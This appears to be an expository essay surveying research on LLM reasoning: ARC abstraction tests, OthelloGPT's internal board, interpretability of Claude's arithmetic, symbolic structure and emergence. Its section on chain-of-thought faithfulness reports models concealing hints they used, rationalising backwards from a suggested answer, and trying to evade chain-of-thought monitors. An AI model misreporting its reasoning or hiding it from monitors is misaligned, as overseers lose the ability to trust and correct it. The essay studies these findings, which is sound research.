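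When the output was right, people gave the intended rule 91% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude, 73% for o3 and 72% for Gemini. The figure for people excludes the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. If none of those people had the intended rule in mind, the figure would fall to 74%, about the same as for the models. That is unlikely, since people can understand a rule and still describe it badly, but the excluded rules make the gap between people and models less certain.

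People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they could not have used the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take some of the same shortcuts if they had to work from text. They reply that high scores on the text version don't justify the claims of humanlike abstraction that others had already based on them. This answers those claims well, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

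In a preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and &. Its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another, and its accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 fell by 6 and 10 percentage points. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models rely on the usual digits. Models may also find rows of symbols harder to read, although GPT-4 did about as well with symbols as with digits on Lewis and Mitchell's simpler matrices.

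A model's rule for a puzzle also often changed between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, a model's rule got the same judgement in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. So a model that gives an unintended rule may well have the intended concept but not have used it that time. Across its four text settings, o3 gave the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test grids.

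### Text and images

The table compares how often each model produced the right output with how often it gave the intended rule, whether or not its output was right. All figures are percentages and cover models that could run Python code. The figures for intended rules with text are calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Model | Text: right output | Text: intended rule | Images: right output | Images: intended rule |
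|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 did slightly better than people, who got 73% of the outputs right. But o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than the rate at which it gave the intended rule, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. If the test is meant to measure whether a model finds the intended abstraction, accuracy overstates both models' ability.

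Claude is an exception because its accuracy slightly understated how often it found the intended rule. It found the rule about as often as o3 but often made a mistake when applying it. It also lost some marks for writing its grids in the wrong format.

When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated the ability of all three models. Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. The models had trouble reading the grids and often got their dimensions wrong, so a model might work out that a square has to move to the edge but draw it one cell out of place. o3's accuracy rose from 6% to 29% when it could run code, probably because it used image-processing software to read the picture.

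All of this assumes that the stated rule reflects how the model solved the puzzle. In over 90% of cases, the rule matched the model's own output grid, even when both were wrong. But a model could still find the answer in some other way and then write a rule that describes it.

### One rule, five uses

In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced the term "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. A short test of a concept works for people because those who misunderstand it tend to do so in familiar ways, which the questions can reveal. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would and still get all the questions right. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tested whether models that could define a concept could also recognise, produce and correct examples of it.

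Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC. After showing a model the usual examples, they tested five uses of the rule, each in a separate conversation:

- writing a Python program that carries out the rule
- judging which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- making up a new pair
- repairing a pair that contains a mistake
- working backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

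In the puzzle with the grey cells, working backwards means putting each grey cell where the colour of its row requires. A person who understood the puzzle would find this easy.

The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles of their own. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each model produced the right output grid and the percentage on which it passed all five uses.

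| Model | Public puzzles: right output | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: right output | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

Gemini and Claude look about equal on the ordinary test, but Gemini passed all five uses much more often. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but passed all five about as often as Claude. Some of the models have also trained on these public puzzles, which gives them an advantage.

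### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

The joint scores, like the consistency scores in *Humanity's First Exam*, are bound to be lower than scores for single answers. But they are higher than they would be if the five results were independent. Multiplying GPT-5.4's five separate scores gives 34%, but it passed all five uses on 47% of the public puzzles. This is because a model tends to pass several uses of a puzzle that is easy for it.

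The separate scores are a fairer comparison with ordinary accuracy, and the differences are much smaller. On the public puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 84% on the ordinary test and averaged 81% across the five uses. The corresponding figures were 89% and 83% for Gemini, 88% and 79% for Claude, and 73% and 62% for MiniMax. Kimi averaged ten points higher across the five uses than it scored on the ordinary test. Some of the uses are also stricter than the ordinary test. A program has to work on hundreds of grids, and a model fails the judging task if it misjudges any of the five pairs.

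To separate the effect of variety from that of asking more questions, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five uses. It failed at least once 25.5% of the time when given five different uses, and 20.2% of the time when given the same use five times. Variety exposed some additional failures, but repetition alone would have exposed most of them. GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent in the main experiment. It passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 of these puzzles were the same.

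The researchers' most striking claim is that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. They examined cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another use. The program matched 21% of these wrong answers on the public puzzles and 17% on the new ones. A correct program should nearly always differ from a wrong answer, so these low rates are unsurprising, but they do show that the mistakes didn't come from consistently applying a bad rule.

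Models that had written a correct program still answered about 9% of questions wrongly on the public puzzles and 24% on the new ones, based on the combined published counts for judging pairs, making new pairs and working backwards. People who know a rule also make slips when they apply it, and a 9% error rate would not usually make anyone doubt that they understood it. The 24% rate is harder to dismiss, though it comes from fewer cases. The models also answered each question in a separate conversation, so they could not look back at the program they had written, as a person who had written down a rule usually could.

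The joint scores on the new puzzles, 1% to 8%, have no proper human comparison. The researchers showed each puzzle to a few members of their own team and kept it if at least one could produce the right grid. They did not ask people to do the other five tasks, one of which requires programming. Some of the wrong pairs in the judging task may also fit another reasonable rule, since ARC's examples seldom allow only one. The models were worst at spotting mistakes made by people, and on the new puzzles they accepted 47% to 71% of these as correct.

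To save money, the researchers also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, which probably matters a great deal. When they tested Claude without a reasoning budget, its joint score on the public puzzles fell from 38% to 22%. A higher setting might raise every model's score, and the best models are now well ahead of the ones tested. PotARCin is therefore good evidence that the ordinary ARC score overstates how reliably these models can use a rule, but it does little to show that they are less reliable than people.

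### Ten tests of the same rule

Another way to check whether a model has worked out the rule is to test it on more grids from the same puzzle. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, and checked them all by hand. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers tested only models with openly available parameters.

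The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its mistakes had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So it seems to have mastered some rules, but applied most of the others unreliably or found only part of them. It did well on puzzles about position, such as finding the centre (83%), and badly on counting (33%) and telling same from different (36%).

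This study supports PotARCin's conclusion that a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has a rule it can reuse. The support isn't entirely independent, because Claas Beger and Ryan Yi worked on both studies, but the models and puzzles were different. The study also has no human scores. Mondorf and colleagues point out that for 69% of the puzzles, at least one of their models solved each of the ten grids, so impossible grids can't explain most of the failures, but people might still find some of the puzzles hard.

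The results show less clearly why the models failed. A model could solve some grids and fail others because it had found an unintended rule or because it had applied the right rule carelessly, and the researchers did not ask the models for their rules. They also trained a small network on the puzzles themselves. When it learned from three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids on only 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, that rose to 58%. At least for that network, the main problem was learning from so few examples, which is what Chollet's definition is about.

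Mondorf and colleagues also found signs of real abstraction. They recorded Qwen's internal activity just after it had read a puzzle's three examples. They checked whether this activity was more similar for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, than for two that required different ones. In a later layer of the network, it was more similar 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, whereas visual features alone gave about 60%.

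The activity was less closely related to ConceptARC's concepts, such as "inside and outside", for which the figure was 65%. Qwen seems to represent operations like "move" across puzzles with quite different rules and layouts, though not necessarily in terms of the designers' concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models notice only surface patterns. The researchers have not yet shown that Qwen uses these representations to solve the puzzles. They suggest testing this by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes.

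## What happens inside a model when it reasons

Since at least 2018, researchers have studied other networks using the kind of experiment that Mondorf and colleagues suggest. These experiments give more direct evidence of how a network reaches its answers than a test score can.

### Reading and editing activations

As text passes through an LLM, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe works on new inputs, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form, though the model may never use it. To check whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads something else, and see whether the model's output changes to match.

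Probes detect only what researchers have thought to look for. An attribution graph instead maps the steps behind a single answer. To make one, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute built from features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. They trace which features affected which others in producing the answer, then test the graph by changing those features in the original network. Anthropic's interpretability team used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, so they may make models look tidier than they are.

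### The board inside OthelloGPT

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the game in *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network that only predicts sequences learns anything about what produces them. They trained a small network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5.

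The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not memorised the games.

Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong when reading the board from the activations. More complex, nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Mitchell writes in her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that this didn't impress her. A powerful probe might compute the board from activations that merely recorded the moves. The researchers' results partly answer this objection, since the same kind of probe got about 26% of the squares wrong on an untrained network. But training might have made the record of moves easier to use without turning it into a representation of the board.

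Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed Mitchell's mind with *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They had the probes classify each square from the player's point of view, as "mine", "yours" or empty, instead of as black, white or empty. Linear probes then got 99.5% of the squares right. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

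The interventions are even better evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, which changes the legal moves. They counted an error for each legal move that the network missed and each illegal one that it predicted. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In positions that no legal game could reach, which the network can't have learned from its training games, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. So OthelloGPT uses an internal board to choose its moves.

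### Many small rules

In 2024, students in a research programme run by Neel Nanda published an interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, on how the network works out the state of the board. They found rules that each cover a small part of the board. According to one, if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who moved. This can be wrong if B4 already held one of the mover's own discs, because the new disc then traps nothing in that row. Later layers have to correct the mistake. The students could not rule out that the network had also learned a single short algorithm, but their best guess was that it had not.

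*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for neurons that follow rules. In the layer examined most closely, short rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal, in a test that excluded moves near the centre of the board. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the network's predictions, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute too.

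Mitchell compares such a system to Ptolemy's circles. It predicts well but isn't compact, and she doubts that it could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. There is some evidence of a more general representation. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes how Chawla and colleagues trained one network on several variants of Othello and found that it represented their boards in largely the same way. They could even use a probe trained on one variant to edit the network's representation of the board in another.

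Brodjian and colleagues found that researchers can't always edit a network's internal board, even when probes can read it. They trained separate networks on Othello and three simpler games. Probes read the board well in all four, but editing became less effective with each simplification of the rules, even in a variant where a player still had to keep track of the whole board. A working probe on an LLM is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads to reason.

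### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimated the size of the sum. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. Suppose the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers starting at $L$, and the other path gives the last digit $d$. The sum is then

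$$s = L + \big((d-L) \bmod 10\big).$$

If the estimate is 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, only 95 fits. No step carries a 1 from one column to the next. But when the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of addition, and learned to add in some other way during training.

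Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had found something similar in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which studied several models with openly available parameters. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a result in a certain range or an input that left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. No single neuron solved the problem, but many together made the right answer more likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

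The method can be more reliable than its name suggests. The rule about last digits is true of every whole number, unlike the clue in the word "not" that helped BERT. Claude's features for the rule were also active in other contexts that required adding the same last digits, such as working out dates in references, so Claude had not just memorized the answer to 36 + 59. But combining the rule with an estimate works only if the estimate is accurate to within about ten, which becomes harder as the numbers grow. The schoolbook method handles longer numbers by repeating the same easy step.

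### Intermediate steps and symbolic structure

Other examples look more like ordinary reasoning. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the Anthropic team replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The model had used the fact that Dallas is in Texas without writing it down, although the graph also showed a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When writing rhyming verse, the model often activated possible rhymes before starting the line that would end with one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that Leela, a chess engine and not an LLM, represented good future moves and that in some positions its choice of the current move depended on them.

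The linguist Tom McCoy, who also led the studies of ciphers, looked for the kind of structure that logic and grammar use. A sentence's meaning depends on which word has which role. If a network simply added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether LLMs solve this by combining each word, or filler, with a role before adding. Their equation for a whole structure is

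$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is the vector for a filler, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ only stretch, rotate and shift the result. As a toy example, let "cats" be 2 and "dogs" be 3, with the role of subject as (1, 0) and object as (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives (2, 3) and "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 2), while plain addition gives 5 for both.

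The researchers fitted this equation to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the problem in every layer with the equation's output. GPT-OSS did almost as well as before. The biggest average loss was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

The researchers could also edit one part of a problem. While GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, which is −14, they subtracted the equation's term for 3 and added its term for 8. The model answered −34, which is correct for −2 + 8 × −4. In a sentence about economists who stopped the polite tourists, they made "polite" apply to the economists instead, without changing the text. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time. The method also worked for many combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out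 when fitting the equation, so the model seems to have a systematic way of combining words and roles.

This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs store only loose associations between words. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because McCoy and colleagues studied how the model represents a problem, not how it solves it. They also chose the possible roles themselves. The equation described GPT-OSS's activations on the syllogisms well, but the model solved only 76% of them, so a structured representation doesn't guarantee a valid inference.

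McCoy and colleagues think that networks approximate symbols without quite implementing them. They discuss an earlier result in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object, which a fully symbolic system would not do. They suggest that a network may learn a neat structure only for combinations like those in its training data.

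People may not reason entirely with symbols either. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Webb and colleagues, 2025) points out that the main evidence for symbols in the mind was how people combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Neural networks now do similar things. The blog post *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* goes further and argues that people learn to manipulate symbols with effort, often with the help of symbols on paper, rather than being born able to do it.

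### What written steps add

A chain of thought lets a model do more computation. A network with 40 layers does 40 rounds of processing for each token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a difficult proof. As Nwadike and colleagues explain, it therefore can't reliably carry out a procedure in a single pass if the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that text becomes part of its input, and the model can continue from there. An idealised version of the network can simulate $t$ steps of any computer program by writing $t$ tokens.

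Writing out steps improves a model's answers, as it did for Claude in de Haan and colleagues' tests of theory of mind. But the gain doesn't prove that a model follows the steps as a reader understands them. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small networks to solve mazes, some on correct search steps and others on steps from unrelated mazes. The second group did about as well, and sometimes better on new kinds of maze. Those networks were far simpler than an LLM, but the steps must have helped them for some reason other than their apparent meaning.

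### Do the steps show where the answer came from?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for an answer they probably would not have chosen without the hint.

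In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models, without giving hints, whether one thing was bigger or later than another, then asked again with the two swapped. A model that consistently says yes to both questions must be wrong about one of them, and its written reasons can't fully explain its answers. They found unfaithful answers of this sort in 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini and 0.04% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it could reason at length.

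These figures for Claude don't conflict, because they measure different things. The hint experiment covers only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The other figure measures how often a certain kind of contradiction appears on ordinary questions, so it misses unfaithful reasoning that is consistent.

Written steps can still contribute to a model's answer when they leave out a hint it used. A model can take a hint into account in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that when a task was too difficult to do without writing out steps, models could hide what they were doing only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. A chain of thought is probably most trustworthy when the model needs it for the computation.

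Even a calculation that a model writes out can be a rationalisation. The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying a cosine by 5, and told it that someone had already got 4. Claude couldn't compute the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to judge models by whether their written steps are valid and faithful, but checking the text alone would not have revealed the backwards reasoning, because every step looked like normal arithmetic.

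### People misreport their reasoning too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

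Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the experiments with hints. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord and set it moving. They usually found the solution within a minute, yet fewer than a third said the moving cord had given them the idea.

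That is close to the rates at which Claude and R1 mentioned their hints, but the experiments are too different for the comparison to mean much. Maier's participants explained themselves afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they think aloud during a task. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is more like the shoppers' explanations, since both came afterwards and were plausible stories about how such things are usually done. An incorrect self-report therefore doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning like a person.

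Mitchell thinks people probably rely on heuristics too, along with abstract models. She adds that people can't learn nearly as many specific rules as an LLM can, and that limits on memory and energy may force them to find more general ones.

### Same algorithm, different hardware

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. A computer and a person with a pencil can both do long division, although one has transistors and the other has neurons. Whether LLMs and people reason by a similar process is a question about their algorithms, so neither the physical differences between chips and brains nor matching answers settle it.

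One way to make this precise is to compare intermediate states. Let $f$ be a step of processing in the network, $g$ a step in the human procedure, and $m$ a map that translates the network's activations into the terms of that procedure. If the algorithms match, then

$$m(f(x)) = g(m(x)),$$

so it makes no difference whether one runs the network and then translates, or translates first and then follows the human procedure. The equation should also hold after someone edits $x$, which is what the interventions test.

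By this standard, Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 doesn't match the schoolbook method, because nothing in it corresponds to the carried 1. It might match another human method, since people add in different ways. Some round 59 up to 60, add 36 and subtract 1, and some check a sum by its size and last digit. On the question about Dallas, Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step, as one would expect a person to do.

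A person who hears the moves of an Othello game would keep a board in mind and use it to find the legal moves. The edits show that OthelloGPT also works out its moves from a board, but it arrives at that board differently. A person would update the previous board after each move. A commenter on the students' report points out that this kind of network can't do that, because its earlier layers can't use the board that a later layer finished for the previous move. The network has to use its eight layers to reconstruct each position from the list of moves, even late in a game of up to 60 moves.

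Another commenter questions whether a bag of heuristics and an algorithm are mutually exclusive. A circuit that adds numbers in parallel looks like a mass of unrelated small operations, but a short description can generate all of them. OthelloGPT's scattered rules might be one algorithm spread out in the same way. McCoy similarly compares LLMs to a pointillist painting, which looks like only dots up close but forms a picture from further away, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026). It is fair to warn against judging a process by its smallest parts. But the claim that an algorithm underlies those parts needs evidence in each case, and nobody in these studies found a short description that generates OthelloGPT's rules.

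The philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada argues in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026) that LLMs and people have probably converged on some of the same principles of intelligent thought. The Dallas example and McCoy's results fit that view, while the addition example shows that a model can perform well without such convergence. Human reasoning is also harder to study than a model's. Researchers can replace Texas with California inside Claude and watch the answer change, but they can't do this to a person, so they have to infer most human algorithms from mistakes, response times and what people say about their own thinking.

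## Capability versus intelligence: the efficiency argument

Even a complete account of how an LLM gets its answers might leave its intelligence in doubt. Engineers know every algorithm in a pocket calculator, and nobody calls it intelligent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that LLMs have at best "emergent capability", and that nobody has yet shown they have "emergent intelligence", which is something more and which people do have. Mitchell and David Krakauer wrote the paper with John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University. They think intelligence is largely the ability to do a lot with few resources, and LLMs need enormous resources for what they do.

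### Emergence as coarse-graining

Their argument starts from what emergence means in the study of complex systems. A coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with a few higher-level variables that still predict what it does. For example, mixing a litre of water at 20 degrees with a litre at 60 gives two litres at about 40. The temperatures "screen off" the molecules, meaning that anyone who knows the temperatures can predict the result without knowing anything about the molecules.

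The equation for matching a network's algorithm to a person's, $m(f(x)) = g(m(x))$, applies here too, at least approximately. In this case $m$ reduces the full state of a system to a few variables, and $g$ can be any short rule that predicts how they change.

Krakauer and colleagues say the word "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

- Scaling: adding more components produces a new organisation that has a short description.
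- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation to become more accurate or efficient.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up a large variety of data.
- Generalisation: abilities that come from one task help with different tasks.

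### Sudden abilities at scale

Only criticality involves abrupt change, and a system can be emergent without it. In LLM research, however, "emergence" has usually meant a sudden jump in a test score. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that large models have and small models lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models.

The standard example is adding two three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, trace these figures to a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues.

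Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps may come from how researchers mark the answers. Exact-match marking gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model gets each of $L$ tokens right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

$$A = p^L.$$

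When answers are five tokens long, a model with $p = 0.5$ gets 3% of them right. At 0.7 it gets 17%, and at 0.9 it gets 59%. The average number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model has improved at an even pace, but someone who counts only perfect answers sees a jump.

The same formula makes the addition example much less dramatic. The table shows the chance of getting each digit right, calculated from the accuracy on whole answers by assuming that every answer has three digits.

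| Parameters | Sums right | Implied chance of getting a digit right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The largest model is also about 13 times the size of the middle one, which is about twice the size of the smallest. For each doubling in size, the chance of getting a digit right rose by about 19 percentage points between the two smaller models and by about 13 between the two larger ones. The calculation is rough, because carrying makes the digits depend on one another and many of the sums have four digits, but the scores can clearly be explained without a sudden new ability.

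Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they asked more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for LLMs, appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

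Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. These are good reasons to care about exact answers, but they don't count against the claim that the underlying skill grew gradually.

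Some jumps seem to remain when the measure changes. Wei found one in transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, and it appeared even in the model's loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that MMLU scores began to improve only after training loss fell below a certain threshold, and that the same threshold appeared in the probability the model assigned to the right answer. But Berti and colleagues cite a study of thousands of models by Sun and Wang, who found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks.

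Luck may explain some of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment with many small networks of each size that differed only in random details such as their starting parameters. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add longer numbers than those in training and a group that did badly. Someone who trains one network of each size may therefore see either a jump or a smooth curve. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also points out that researchers devised the smoother measures used by Schaeffer's side only after seeing the jumps, so it is unclear how well such measures would predict the next one.

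Krakauer and colleagues think this dispute overlooks the main question, which is whether a larger network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a shorter description. A curve of test scores can't show that, whether it is smooth or not. Nobody calls it emergence when a program suddenly starts to work because a programmer has added the last missing piece.

### What training puts in

They also hold LLMs to a stricter standard than fluids because the two get their structure in different ways. A fluid is a "knowledge-out" system, in which complex patterns arise from nearly identical molecules following the same simple rules. Brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in a lot of structured information from complicated surroundings. Training adjusts each of an LLM's parameters individually, so it may simply have built in an impressive ability.

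A knowledge-in system can still be emergent. In a flock, for example, each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the group, and the flock avoids obstacles. But Krakauer and colleagues say that behaviour alone is not enough evidence of emergence in such systems, and that researchers also have to find the higher-level variables and the mechanism that produces them.

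By this standard, the evidence is better than they suggest. They name OthelloGPT's internal board as a possible example but call the evidence that the network uses it weak. Yet editing the board changed the network's moves almost exactly as the rules require. McCoy and colleagues' equation for GPT-OSS's activations comes even closer to their definition. The model did almost as well when the equation's output replaced those activations, so most of what the equation left out made little difference, at least to how the model represents a problem.

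Krakauer and colleagues also quote Anthropic's researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even Claude's simple answers, and compare LLMs to the absurdly complicated machines in Rube Goldberg's cartoons. But a record of every neuron involved in a person's answer would be massively complex too. By their own definition, emergence depends on whether a simpler description exists at a higher level.

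### More with less

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even an LLM with emergent capabilities would not necessarily be intelligent. Calculators use efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but they can't detect similarities between these methods or adapt one to a new purpose. The inverse-square law says that doubling the distance from a source cuts its effect to a quarter. It applies to gravity, electric forces and sound, so a physicist who understands it in one area can use it in another. Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as the internal use of coarse-grainings, or simplified descriptions like this law, to solve a broad range of problems. People often connect these descriptions by analogy.

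Mitchell and Krakauer describe intelligence as doing "more with less", as opposed to "more with more". For example, a system could add any two three-digit numbers correctly by storing the answers for all 810,000 pairs. It would need another 81 million answers for pairs of four-digit numbers, while a child who has learned to add column by column would need no new rule. By this definition, the child is more intelligent, even though the system has more knowledge.

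LLMs don't store answers in this way, but they contain so much knowledge that their abilities are hard to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language may already contain a fairly complete description of the world, or of the ways people reason about it. If so, a model that absorbed enough text could do many things without forming any compact ideas of its own. They admit there is no definitive evidence about how much language contains.

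Mitchell and Krakauer write that a gifted mathematician is not just a collection of calculators, and quote Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is "the art of giving the same name to different things". Their comparison with calculators has since become harder to defend. In 2026, OpenAI's model did something like what Poincaré described when it used Roman Sauer's favourite trick on two almost unrelated problems. Calculators don't transfer ideas between problems, though the model may have used far more resources than a mathematician would.

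### Is efficiency part of intelligence?

Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, using compact, adaptable ideas and as little energy as possible. Their definition is close to Chollet's, which they cite, but it combines several kinds of efficiency that don't always occur together.

The case for counting efficiency as part of intelligence is weakest for energy. If a company moved a model to chips that used a tenth of the electricity, the model would give the same answers, and nobody would say it had become more intelligent.

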